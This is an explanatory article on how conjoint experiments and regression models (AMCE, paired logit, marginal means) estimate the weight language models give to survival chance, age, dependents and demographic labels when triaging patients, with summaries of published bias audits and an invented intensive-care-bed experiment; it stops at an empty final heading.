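# Conjoint and regression analysis of language models' triage choices

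## What it means to decompose a triage choice

Conjoint analysis and regression analysis estimate how much each feature of an option affects a choice, using many choices between options that differ in several features at once. Researchers first used these methods to study people, such as shoppers, voters and doctors. They now also use them to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, including how the models triage patients, or sort them by priority. Hospitals are already piloting language models as decision support for triage. A model choosing which of two patients gets a scarce treatment may base its choice on their chances of survival, their race, or several features together.

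Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed left, and two patients will die without it. Patient A is 70 years old, White, has no dependents and has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed. Patient B is 40, Black, has two young children and has a 40% chance. Someone gives these facts to a language model and asks who should get the bed. The model chooses Patient B.

The answer goes against survival chance, so something else outweighed it. But age, children and race all differ as well, and any of them could have done it. Suppose that a model adds up a score for Patient B and picks B whenever the total is above zero. Here are three models that would do so:

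| Difference between the patients | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B's survival chance is 20 percentage points lower | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B is 30 years younger | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| B has two children, A has none | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| B is Black, A is White | 0 | −1 | +3 |
| Total for B | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Model 1 favours the young. Model 2 favours parents and counts being Black slightly against a patient. In Model 3, race decides. All three pick B by the same margin, so asking the same question a hundred times would not separate them. One cannot even infer from the answer whether the model leans towards Black patients or away from them. (It might also just lean towards whichever patient comes second in the text. That would be a *position effect*, and it has nothing to do with either patient.)

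A question like this, which asks the model to choose which of two patients gets a scarce resource, is an *allocation dilemma*. The *vignette* is the clinical story and wording around the patients, including the hospital, the last bed and the question at the end. Survival chance, age, dependents and race are *attributes*. A value of an attribute, such as 70 years for age, is a *level*, and a patient's full set of levels is a *profile*. Decomposing the choice means estimating the numbers in the table for a real model, where they can't be looked up. A *conjoint experiment* does this by varying the attributes independently across many dilemmas, so that younger and older patients are equally likely to be Black and equally likely to have the better survival chance. Researchers then estimate from the model's choices how much each attribute counts.

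A *criterion weight* is how strongly a candidate reason for priority, such as survival chance, affects the choice. A *group effect* is how much a demographic or social label affects it when the other stated attributes stay the same. Both are estimated in the same way from the same regression. The distinction between them depends on which attributes ought to count, which cannot be determined by regression. Survival chance is a reason for priority on most views, and race is one on very few. Age and dependents are harder to classify because ethical principles of allocation conflict on whether they should count.

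### Changing one label at a time

Much of the published work on bias in medical language models uses a simpler design, the counterfactual audit. The researcher changes only one label in a case and compares the answers. In the bed dilemma, that could mean making Patient A Black and Patient B White. Model 3 would then switch to Patient A. Model 1 would stay with B, correctly showing no race effect. Model 2 does have a race effect, but it would also stay with B, because the swap raises its total for B from +1 to +3. A swap exposes a group effect when the effect is large enough to change the answer in that case, or when the researcher repeats the question often enough to see the frequencies shift.

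Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published such an audit in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. They compared these with a baseline from physicians and with each model's own answers to the unlabelled case. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), citing the abstract, reports that the models directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. For some LGBTQIA+ labels, the models recommended a mental health assessment six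 to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled high-income.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the study, used 500 cases in 24 versions. For each model and question, it averaged the absolute gap between the labelled groups and the unlabelled control. Across models, the average gap ranged from 2.2% to 25.0% on mental health and from 0.7% to 2.3% on triage priority, the question closest to an allocation dilemma. Even the triage figures may be too high, because absolute gaps can't be negative, so random variation raises their average, and the study did not repeat its runs to measure that variation.

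Their printed examples also raise a doubt about the unlabelled control. For a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box, most of the models added a mental health assessment when the text described the patient as gay, bisexual or transgender, but also when it described the patient as heterosexual. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from mentioning sexual orientation at all in a case about back pain, though not all of it, since the preprint puts the rate for LGBTQIA+ patients about 32% above the rate for heterosexual ones. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports a similar result for triage: certain added words shifted the severity that models assigned, whether the wording was positive or negative. It is therefore safer to compare differently labelled patients with each other than with an unlabelled control.

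In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) compared demographic labels with each other. They took the public records of 205 emergency patients and wrote 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six race categories. After they dropped patients with mostly missing data, 2,280 scenarios remained. Seven models rated each scenario on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale used in American emergency departments that runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (not urgent). GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average of 2.38 and White men an average of 3.05, a gap of two-thirds of a level, although the clinical facts were the same. When the researchers had the model reason step by step first, this gap shrank to less than a quarter of a level.

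In the article's own tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant effect of sex, race or the two combined, which contradicts its statement that every model showed a significant bias of some kind. Race had a significant effect in the other five models, but the size of the effect varied widely. Llama 3.1 70B passed the same significance threshold as GPT-4o-mini, yet Llama's averages for all 12 groups differ by at most 0.06 of a level.

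### What a label swap establishes

The design supports a causal claim. If only the label changed, and the answers changed by more than chance, then the label caused the difference. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of audits of language models' decisions, shows what can happen when something else differs too. In one part of its hiring experiment, the applications with Black names were weaker, with baseline ratings averaging 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names. The apparent race effect in that part reflected this difference in quality. The main experiment paired every application with every name group, so both averages were 3.18.

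Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some differences in triage level are due to chance. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, changed the patient's gender and first name in 9,346 emergency cases and gave both versions to five models. The triage level differed between versions in 9.9% of cases for the most consistent model and 43.8% for the least consistent, Nemotron-3-Super. They count any rate above 5% as sensitivity to gender. But when they removed name, age and gender, which should make the two versions nearly identical, Nemotron-3-Super still gave different levels 63.5% of the time, so most of its changes in the gender swap are probably noise.

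The direction of the changes is better evidence than their rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its level in 12.0% of cases with the labels and 11.9% without them. With the labels, however, the changes went against the woman 2.15 times as often as against the man, in roughly 8% of cases compared with 4%. Without them the ratio was 1.00, or 1.25 in a follow-up that kept the patient's age. This model therefore has a gender effect that can't be seen in the overall rate of changed answers.

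### What it leaves out

Lee and colleagues swapped labels without varying any clinical fact, so their comparison cannot show whether a gap of two-thirds of a triage level is equivalent to a slight fever or a collapsing blood pressure. In the bed dilemma, a survival gap of 20 percentage points is worth 2. If every percentage point counts equally, the race effect in Model 3 would override any survival gap below 30 points, and the one in Model 2 any gap below 10. The amount of one attribute that offsets a given amount of another is the *trade-off rate*, and an experiment that doesn't vary survival chance cannot measure how much survival chance offsets a label.

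The size of a label's effect also depends on which cases the researchers choose. A small group effect can decide a close case, but even a strong one may change nothing when one patient is obviously sicker. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 34 versions of each of 100 dizziness cases and repeated each version ten times. They found that the differences between labels shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This is called an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on the level of another.

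The effect of a housing label can even change sign. In the dizziness cases, the models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for patients experiencing homelessness than for patients without a label. The 2024 preprint had found the opposite, and so did a later audit, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI*, which used the Omar team's questions on OpenEvidence, a clinical model that draws its answers from the medical literature. OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening in 78 to 87% of responses about unhoused patients, against 9% without a label, while its triage recommendations stayed consistent. The effect of a housing label may therefore be meaningful only as an average over a given set of cases and models.

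These audits also assess one patient at a time, so a model can rate every version of a case as urgent without disadvantaging anyone. In an allocation dilemma, whatever moves the model towards one patient moves it away from the other, so small leanings that hardly matter in a rating can affect the choice.

Some recent studies vary labels and other features together. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 vignettes under 16 combinations of conditions. According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the odds of a less urgent recommendation rose by a factor of 11.7 when a vignette played down the patient's symptoms, while race and gender had no significant effect. A modest race effect could easily have gone undetected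 in 960 responses, but readers can at least compare its possible size with the effect of playing down symptoms. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) is closer to the bed dilemma. The model divides its recommendation between two patients, in the severe version for a single treatment slot, and the experiment pairs social descriptions such as "lower-income background" with a measured clinical gap. The gap is the difference between the two patients' expected benefits, each calculated as the probability of success multiplied by the years of healthy life that success would bring.

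### Where the methods come from

Psychologists began recovering weights from judgments in the 1950s and 1960s, long before language models existed. They treated the facts in front of a clinician as predictors and the clinician's judgments as the outcome, and fitted a regression linking the two. Hoffman's *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) is the classic statement of this approach, later called policy capturing. The regression need not describe what the clinician was thinking, but it can predict the judgments well. In one diagnostic task that *Man vs Model of Man* analysed, the models of the clinicians were generally more accurate than the clinicians. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) summarises research comparing captured weights with the ones people report, which shows that people have real but partial self-knowledge. Asking people for their weights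 is therefore a poor substitute for estimating them from judgments. Conjoint analysis arose separately in the mathematical psychology of the 1960s and spread through market research from the 1970s. In 2014, *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, by Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, gave political scientists a version that randomises all the attributes and is used to estimate the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). The AMCE is the average change in the probability that a profile wins when one attribute changes level, taken over the distribution of the others.

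Researchers have since applied both traditions to language models. They have given models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) ran a conjoint experiment on a language model asked to recommend one of five hotels, each with seven randomly assigned attributes. It traced its design both to conjoint analysis and to hiring studies that send out paired applications differing in one characteristic. In the policy-capturing tradition, *Represented but misread* (2026) fitted regressions to language models' judgments of whether reviews were deceptive. After the later stages of training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They also ignored first-person pronouns, the best single clue available.

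## Designing the dilemmas

A conjoint experiment on triage starts with a list of attributes and the levels each can take. Take an invented experiment, the bed experiment, built around the last intensive care bed:

| Attribute | Levels |
| --- | --- |
| Chance of surviving with the bed | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% |
| Age | 30, 50, 70 |
| Dependents | 0, 2 |
| Gender | Man, woman |
| Group | A, B |

Groups A and B stand for any two labels whose effect a researcher wants to measure, such as two racial categories. The patients are now called Patient 1 and Patient 2 to avoid confusion with the groups. Both will die without the bed, so a patient's chance of surviving with it is also the benefit of receiving it. The levels combine into 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 profiles, which form 96 × 95 ÷ 2 = 4,560 distinct pairs. In one pair, Patient 1 is a 70-year-old man in group A with no dependents and a 60% chance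 of survival, and Patient 2 is a 30-year-old woman in group B with two dependents and a 40% chance.

### Choosing the levels

Four survival levels let the researcher check whether going from 20% to 40% counts as much as going from 60% to 80%, which two levels can't show. Age also needs more than two levels. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, asked a GPT-5 chat model to choose between patients aged 30, 60 or 90. The model treated 30- and 60-year-olds about alike and chose 90-year-olds much less often, so an experiment with only the two younger ages would have found no age effect.

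The range of an attribute's levels affects how important the attribute appears. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, had seven language models recommend one of five fictional family doctors. Patient ratings accounted for 37.7% of the total importance of all attributes and the visit fee for 24.1%. The fees ran from $90 to $190. If they had run from $130 to $150, the fee would have looked less important, even if the models gave each dollar the same weight. In the bed experiment, if survival chances ran only from 48% to 52%, even a slight group effect could outweigh the difference in survival. If the range were very wide, large survival gaps would decide most dilemmas, and the group label could change few of the choices. The safest range covers the gaps a hospital would actually face.

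### Drawing the attributes independently

The researcher next draws the level of each patient's attributes independently. Among real patients, older ones tend to have lower chances of survival. The table compares 16 pairs from an invented set of hospital records with 16 pairs from independent draws. Each pair has one 30-year-old and one 70-year-old. The last two columns show the choices of two models, one that uses only survival chance and one that uses only age.

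| Type of pair | Pairs in records | Pairs in independent draws | Survival-only model picks | Age-only model picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger patient has the better chance | 15 | 6 | Younger | Younger |
| Chances are equal | 1 | 4 | Either | Younger |
| Older patient has the better chance | 0 | 6 | Older | Younger |

In the 16 pairs from the records, the survival-only model picks the younger patient at least 15 times and the age-only model does so every time, so the two are hard to tell apart. With independent draws, the survival-only model picks the younger patient about half the time, while the age-only model still does so every time. Most of this difference comes from the six pairs in which the older patient has the better chance of survival, a combination that doesn't occur in the records.

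A bigger set of records would include a few. But real notes also mention details such as frailty and earlier admissions, which correlate with age and could affect the model's choice. Gandhi and Balas used synthetic patients for a similar reason, since occupation and social position can correlate with real differences in illness and prognosis. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that with fully independent draws, the difference between the win rates of two levels already estimates the AMCE.

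Attributes can be assigned independently even if some levels appear more often than others, but those frequencies change the average effects when attributes interact. Suppose that being in group B lowers a patient's chance of getting the bed by 10 percentage points if the patient has no dependents, and has no effect otherwise. The average effect is then 5 points if half the patients have no dependents, and 8 points if 80% have none. Zhao and Ding (2021) show in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* that, in general, the average effect of one attribute depends on how the analyst weights the levels of another if and only if the two interact.

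De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, found that 88% of the conjoint articles they reviewed in political science journals made all levels equally likely. They reanalysed one study in which a congressional candidate's gender had almost no effect on American voters' choices (−0.09 percentage points). When they weighted the profiles to match actual members of Congress and separated the parties, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. In triage dilemmas, however, copying the full mix of real patients would bring back the correlation between age and survival. De la Cuesta and colleagues describe a compromise in which each attribute is drawn independently but at its real frequency. This gives the right average effect only if there are no interactions among three or more attributes.

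### Full, random and fractional designs

A *full factorial* design uses every combination of levels. In the bed experiment that means all 96 profiles, and it is feasible to give a language model all 4,560 pairs of them too. Larger experiments can't include every pair. Gandhi and Balas used all 8,748 profiles that their eight attributes allowed. Those profiles could form about 38 million pairs, so they put each profile in only one pair per vignette.

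A *random* design draws each dilemma independently at random. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 random pairs of fictional immigrants, 10,000 in all, with nine attributes per immigrant, and asked which immigrant in each pair to admit. Any allowed combination of attributes can appear, so with enough dilemmas a researcher can estimate any interaction. In a small sample, one group may happen to have better survival chances, but the researcher can check for this before querying the model.

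A *fractional factorial* design uses a subset of combinations that the researcher selects systematically. It is common in surveys because people can't answer thousands of questions. *Understanding preferences for HIV care and treatment in Zambia* started from 162 profiles and 13,041 possible pairs, and the researchers gave up detecting interactions to reduce the number. *What influences individual preferences for responsiveness in oral health services?*, a survey in Türkiye, had 96 combinations, as many as the bed experiment. The researchers reduced them to 24 choices and split these into two questionnaires of 12.

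To see what a fraction gives up, take only dependents, gender and group, which have eight combinations. Here is one half of them, with the scores from a model that gives 2 points to women with dependents and nothing to anyone else:

| Dependents | Gender | Group | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Man | B | 0 |
| 0 | Woman | A | 0 |
| 2 | Man | A | 0 |
| 2 | Woman | B | 2 |

The half is balanced in that every level appears twice, once with each level of every other attribute. Still, group B averages 1 point and group A 0, so the model seems to favour group B, although group plays no part in its scores. In the full set of eight, both groups average 0.5.

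Statisticians call this confounding. According to *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), when a design uses a half fraction of three two-level attributes, each main effect cannot be separated from the interaction of the other two. The estimate for group is the group effect plus the interaction between dependents and gender, so researchers who use this design must assume that the interaction is small.

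Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations separates more effects. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an industrial experiment that tested four factors in eight runs instead of 16. This design separates main effects from two-way interactions, but each two-way interaction is indistinguishable from one other. If survival chance had only two levels, the same design could confuse the interaction between survival and group with the interaction between dependents and gender. NIST shows that four well-chosen extra runs would separate every two-way interaction involving one selected factor from all the other two-way interactions. With eight two-level factors, 48 of the 256 combinations are enough to estimate every main effect and two-way interaction if higher-order interactions are negligible.

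At the other extreme, *Prioritizing strategies for comprehensive liver cancer control in Asia* covered eleven two-level attributes in only 12 questions. That is enough to estimate eleven main effects and a constant, but none of the 55 two-way interactions.

Assuming that attributes don't interact is risky in triage, where Tessler and colleagues found that labels had smaller effects when the clinical information was clearer. Language models also don't tire, which removes most of the usual reason for testing only a small fraction of the possible dilemmas. A full or random design is generally better unless each answer is expensive.

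### Labels or names

The group can appear in the text as an explicit label, such as "Black", or through a name. Gandhi and Balas used labels. Gillani and Baig used names, such as Dr. Priya Sharma, with four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity. They also planned to test whether the particular name mattered within a combination. Names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or South Asian doctor raised the chance of a recommendation by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points compared with names that suggested a White doctor.

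A name is closer to what many medical records contain, but it may also suggest class, religion or native language. Hainmueller and colleagues raise this problem with an immigration experiment that changed a man's name, face and country of origin together, so its results can't show which associated trait people responded to. Using several names per group averages out the oddities of single names, but not an association they all share.

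An explicit label is clearer than a name but more conspicuous, and a model trained against discrimination might react to the label itself. Finding no effect with labels therefore doesn't show that names have none, or the reverse. The bed experiment uses labels.

### Ruling out combinations

A researcher might remove all 16 profiles of 70-year-olds with two dependents because they seem implausible. The experiment could then measure the effect of dependents only among 30- and 50-year-olds, and compare 70-year-olds with younger patients only among those without dependents. If the researcher compared all patients by age, only the younger groups would include patients with dependents, so part of the effect of dependents would show up as an effect of age.

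*Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) gives the correction for a similar case. If an experiment excludes doctors with a fourth-grade education, a comparison of doctors with gardeners must also exclude gardeners with that education. Hainmueller and colleagues removed only combinations too unrealistic for people to evaluate meaningfully. A 70-year-old raising two grandchildren is unusual but easy to imagine, so the bed experiment keeps all 96 profiles.

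### Which patients to pair

If being younger and having dependents both count in a patient's favour, then in 2,496 of the 4,560 pairs one patient does at least as well as the other on survival, age and dependents, and better on at least one. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* advises against including options that are better on everything, because people will always choose them and those choices reveal nothing about their trade-offs.

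An audit has reasons to keep these pairs. Removing them would assume that youth and dependents count in a patient's favour, which is one of the things the audit is meant to test. It would also bring back a correlation, because in the remaining pairs the patient with the better survival chance would tend to be older or have no dependents. If a model still picks the worse-placed patient whenever that patient is in group B, that is strong evidence of a group effect. Some of the pairs can also help check whether a model understands the task. *Patient and Public Acceptance of Digital Technologies in Health Care* includes a choice with one clearly superior option to test this in people. A model that often chooses a patient with a 20% chance of survival over an otherwise identical patient with an 80% chance may have misread the question.

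Gandhi and Balas excluded pairs that differed on fewer than two attributes, to avoid trivial comparisons. In the bed experiment, this rule would remove 384 pairs, including the 48 in which the patients differ only by group. Those 48 are worth keeping because they come closest to a label swap within a pair.

Another common rule is *minimal overlap*, under which the options share as few levels as possible. For a two-level attribute such as group, every dilemma would have one patient from each group. With independent draws, only about half do. Minimal overlap gives more information about the group effect from each dilemma, but it also changes the size of the AMCE. Suppose a model chooses the group B patient in 60% of mixed pairs. If all pairs are mixed, group B patients are chosen 60% of the time and group A patients 40%, a difference of 20 percentage points. With independent draws, half the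 pairs have two patients from the same group. The model chooses one of the two, so patients in these pairs are chosen 50% of the time. Overall, group B patients are chosen 55% of the time and group A patients 45%, a difference of 10 points for the same model.

Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues more generally that the AMCE mixes preferences with effects of how the choices are composed. He proposes a separate measure of preferences, the average component preference. Researchers can use either pairing rule, but readers need to know which rule each audit used before comparing two audits. The bed experiment uses independent draws.

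### Vignettes and order

The researcher then writes each pair into a vignette. Mao and Zhao listed each attribute on its own line and asked for a one-word answer. Results from a single wording might not hold for others, so Gillani and Baig spread 3,024 sets of doctors evenly over 27 prompts, combining three descriptions of the person asking with nine paraphrases. They also repeated 189 sets with the lines in reverse order. The story in each vignette must also be chosen independently of the patients' attributes. If older patients appeared mostly in stories about ventilators and younger ones in stories about transplants, the type of treatment could distort the estimated effect of age.

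The same applies to the order in which the patients are listed. Gandhi and Balas's model chose the first patient in 76.6% of its decisions, and if the younger patient were always listed first, that tendency would look like a preference for youth. Randomizing the order removes the link between age and position on average. Asking about every pair in both orders removes it exactly, but doubles the bed experiment to 9,120 questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used both orders after early tests showed order effects, and recommends random order when using both costs too much.

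Gillani and Baig fixed all their choice sets before the main data collection, so every model answered the same questions and the researchers couldn't adjust them after seeing the results.

### Why prognosis has to vary

Gandhi and Balas told their model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. This is a good way to find group effects, because the prompt gives no medical reason for consistently preferring one group. But like a label swap, it can't measure how large a difference in survival chance would offset a group preference.

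Suppose two models each add 3 points for a patient in group B. The first also adds 0.1 points for every percentage point of survival chance, and the second adds 0.01. When both patients have the same prognosis, survival cancels out, so the two models favour group B equally, however many such dilemmas the researcher asks. When the prognoses differ, a survival gap of more than 30 percentage points outweighs the group effect in the first model. In the second, even the largest gap in the bed experiment, 60 percentage points, adds only 0.6 points.

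Gandhi and Balas add that making a model choose between medically equal patients can turn social details into tiebreakers, which probably makes the effects look larger than they would be in practice. The bed experiment has 1,104 such pairs, in which both patients have the same chance of survival. In the other 3,456, the chances differ, so the model can choose based on survival alone or also take the group label into account.

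## Estimating how much each attribute counts

A researcher can compare how often the model gives the bed to patients with different levels of an attribute. This requires almost no assumptions about how the model chooses. Alternatively, the researcher can fit an equation to the choices, which requires more assumptions but predicts the model's choice for any pair of patients.

### The average marginal component effect

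Comparing win rates estimates the AMCE. For the group label, its formal definition is:

AMCE = E[ Y(B, R) − Y(A, R) ]

Y(B, R) is 1 if the model would give the bed to a patient in group B when everything else about the dilemma is R, and 0 if it wouldn't. R covers the patient's other attributes and all the attributes of the competing patient. E is the average over the distribution from which the researcher draws R. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so E also averages over repeated answers.

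Hainmueller and colleagues explain the definition as a hypothetical calculation. A researcher would take one patient and one competitor, change only the patient's group, and record the change in the probability that the patient is chosen. The researcher would repeat this for every other combination of patient and competitor, then average the changes, weighting each combination by its probability in the distribution. This is impossible with people, because nobody can answer the same question afresh with a different label. A language model can answer both versions in separate conversations, but the researcher would need a new set of swaps for every attribute. If the attributes are drawn at random instead, the researcher can use one set of answers to estimate the effects of all of them.

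Estimating the AMCE from the observed choices requires three assumptions. One, called no carryover, is that earlier questions don't affect later answers. This holds if every dilemma starts a new conversation. If the researcher presents several dilemmas in one conversation, Hainmueller and colleagues suggest comparing the results from the first question with those from later ones.

Another assumption is that the order of the two patients makes no difference. This may not hold, since Gandhi and Balas's model strongly favoured the first patient. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* also reports that the order of candidates influenced language models choosing between people. Hainmueller and colleagues use the assumption to pool first-listed and second-listed profiles. If order does matter but is random, comparing win rates still estimates a meaningful quantity, the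 average effect over both positions.

The last assumption, which the design guarantees, is that the researcher randomises the attributes and gives every combination under study some chance of appearing.

### Why win rates are enough

None of these assumptions requires the model to add up points. For example, a model might always give the bed to the patient with the better chance of survival, to the group B patient if the chances are equal, and to either patient at random if they also belong to the same group. With four equally likely survival levels, the chances are equal in a quarter of the pairs. Moving a patient from group A to group B matters only in those pairs, where it raises the patient's probability of getting the bed from 0 to ½ against a group B patient and from ½ to 1 against a group A patient. The AMCE of being in group B rather than group A is therefore ¼ × ½, or 12.5 percentage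 points.

Comparing win rates gives the same answer. Patients in group B win 56.25% of the time and patients in group A 43.75%, a difference of 12.5 points. This works because random draws give both groups, on average, the same mix of survival chances, ages and competitors, so only the label can explain the difference.

A linear regression estimates the AMCEs of all the attributes at once. Each patient gets a row in the data, with an outcome of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The predictors are indicators for every level except one reference level per attribute. In the bed experiment this means three indicators for survival, two for age and one each for dependents, gender and group.

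*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* proves that the coefficients of this regression equal the AMCEs even if the true preferences are nonlinear or full of interactions. Independent draws make the indicators for one attribute uncorrelated with those for any other, so the least-squares problem splits into a separate problem for each attribute. Within one attribute, the indicators can reproduce the average win rate at every level exactly. Each coefficient is then the difference between a level's win rate and the reference level's. (In a finite sample, chance correlations make the two estimates differ slightly.)

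The proof fails if the attributes are correlated. In *Factorial Experiments, Conjoints, AMEs, and AMCEs*, Pepinsky simulates two factors that can each be on or off. Turning the second factor on lowers the outcome by 2 when the first is off and raises it by 2 when the first is on. The first factor is on half the time, so the average effect of the second is zero. But the second factor is on in 50% of the cases where the first is off and in 80% of those where it is on. An additive regression then gives an expected coefficient of −0.44 for the second factor, and Pepinsky's estimates were often negative and statistically significant. Pepinsky calls this negative number the AMCE, but by Hainmueller and colleagues' definition the AMCE is still zero, and the regression estimate is wrong because the factors are correlated. Including the interaction and averaging over the first factor would give the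 correct value of zero.

### The paired logit model

The *paired logit model* can predict who gets the bed in a particular pair, which an AMCE can't do because it is an average. In this model, each patient has a score, which is the sum of their levels multiplied by coefficients. A random error is added to each score, and the patient with the higher total gets the bed. Mao and Zhao used a model of this kind for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's choices between immigrants, and *Citizen Participation in Patient Prioritization Policy Decisions* used one for people's choices between patients. Both draw the errors from a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, so the model becomes a logistic regression on the differences between the two patients.

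Let p be the probability that the first-listed patient wins, and take every difference as first-listed minus second-listed. Suppose that the bed experiment gives these coefficients for an invented language model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.50 + 0.05 × survival difference − 0.02 × age difference + 0.10 × dependents difference + 0.30 × group B difference + 0 × gender difference

The constant, 0.50, is the advantage of being listed first. *A Multinational European Study of Patient Preferences for Novel Diagnostics* includes the same kind of term to control for people's tendency to prefer the option on the left or the right. Here is the calculation for one pair of men:

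| Attribute | Listed first | Listed second | Contribution to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of survival | 60% | 80% | −20 × 0.05 = −1.00 |
| Age | 50 | 70 | −20 × −0.02 = +0.40 |
| Dependents | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.10 = +0.20 |
| Group | A | B | −1 × 0.30 = −0.30 |
| Gender | Man | Man | 0 |
| Position | First | Second | +0.50 |
| Total | | | −0.20 |

A score of −0.20 means a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.2), so the first man gets the bed 45% of the time. If the vignette listed him second, his chance would fall to 23%. If he stayed first and his competitor belonged to group A, his score would be +0.10 and his chance 52.5%, so in this pair the group label is enough to change which patient is more likely to get the bed.

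Statistical software usually estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed choices most probable. The result depends on the form of the equation. Using a single coefficient of 0.05 per survival point means assuming that every point counts equally, and Hainmueller and colleagues note that such assumptions are often difficult to justify. A researcher can check this one by estimating separate coefficients for 40%, 60% and 80% survival, each compared with 20%. If every point does count equally, the coefficients should be close to 1, 2 and 3.

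### Four ways to report an effect

Exponentiating a coefficient gives an *odds ratio*. For group B it is e^0.30, or 1.35, so the label multiplies a patient's odds of winning by 1.35 in every pair. This doesn't make the patient 35% more likely to win, because the same odds ratio changes the probability more when the decision is close. In the pair above, the competitor's label changed the first man's chance of winning by 7.5 percentage points. If two patients differ only in their chance of survival, 80% for the first-listed and 20% for the other, moving the weaker patient from group A to group B lowers the first patient's chance of winning from 97.1% to 96.1%.

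The researcher gets an AMCE from the logit model by predicting the outcome for each profile twice, once with each label, and averaging the difference. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* describes the same procedure in medical research, under the name regression standardisation. The table shows the results for the invented model, assuming that all levels are equally likely and that each patient is equally likely to come first.

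| Change in one patient | Coefficient total | Odds ratio | AMCE, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of survival instead of 20% | +3.00 | 20.1 | +50.6 |
| Age 70 instead of 30 | −0.80 | 0.45 | −12.9 |
| Two dependents instead of none | +0.20 | 1.22 | +3.2 |
| Group B instead of group A | +0.30 | 1.35 | +4.8 |
| Woman instead of man | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the logit equation is right, a direct comparison of win rates would give the same AMCEs as the logit model with enough data, though the logit model can be more precise. The direct comparison would still be right if the equation were wrong.

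A *marginal mean* is the win rate of a level. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, defines it as the probability that respondents choose a profile with a given level, averaged over the other attributes. The invented model's marginal means are 24.7%, 41.0%, 59.0% and 75.3% for the four survival levels, and 47.6% and 52.4% for groups A and B. Subtracting one marginal mean from another gives the AMCE. Going from 40% to 60% survival raises the win rate by 18.0 points and each of the other two steps raises it by 16.3, although every step adds 1 to the score.

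Marginal means are better for comparing two models. In Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, the problem is that researchers compare AMCEs between groups of respondents, although the apparent differences depend on the reference level. The same can happen with language models. Suppose these are two models' win rates by age:

| Age | Model X | Model Y |
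| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 50% | 60% |
| 70 | 40% | 40% |

Model X and Model Y both choose 70-year-olds 40% of the time, but which model looks harsher towards the old depends on the reference age. With 30 as the reference, the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of being 70 is −20 points for Model X and −10 for Model Y, so Model X looks harsher. With 50 as the reference, the figures are −10 and −20, so Model Y looks harsher.

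However, two groups can have equal marginal means and still make different decisions. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, gave language models the demographic details of people who had taken part in published conjoint studies and had the models answer in their place. The models often came close to people's choice frequencies for individual levels, but they poorly reproduced which complete profiles people chose, what each person chose and how large the effects were.

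### The average depends on the patients

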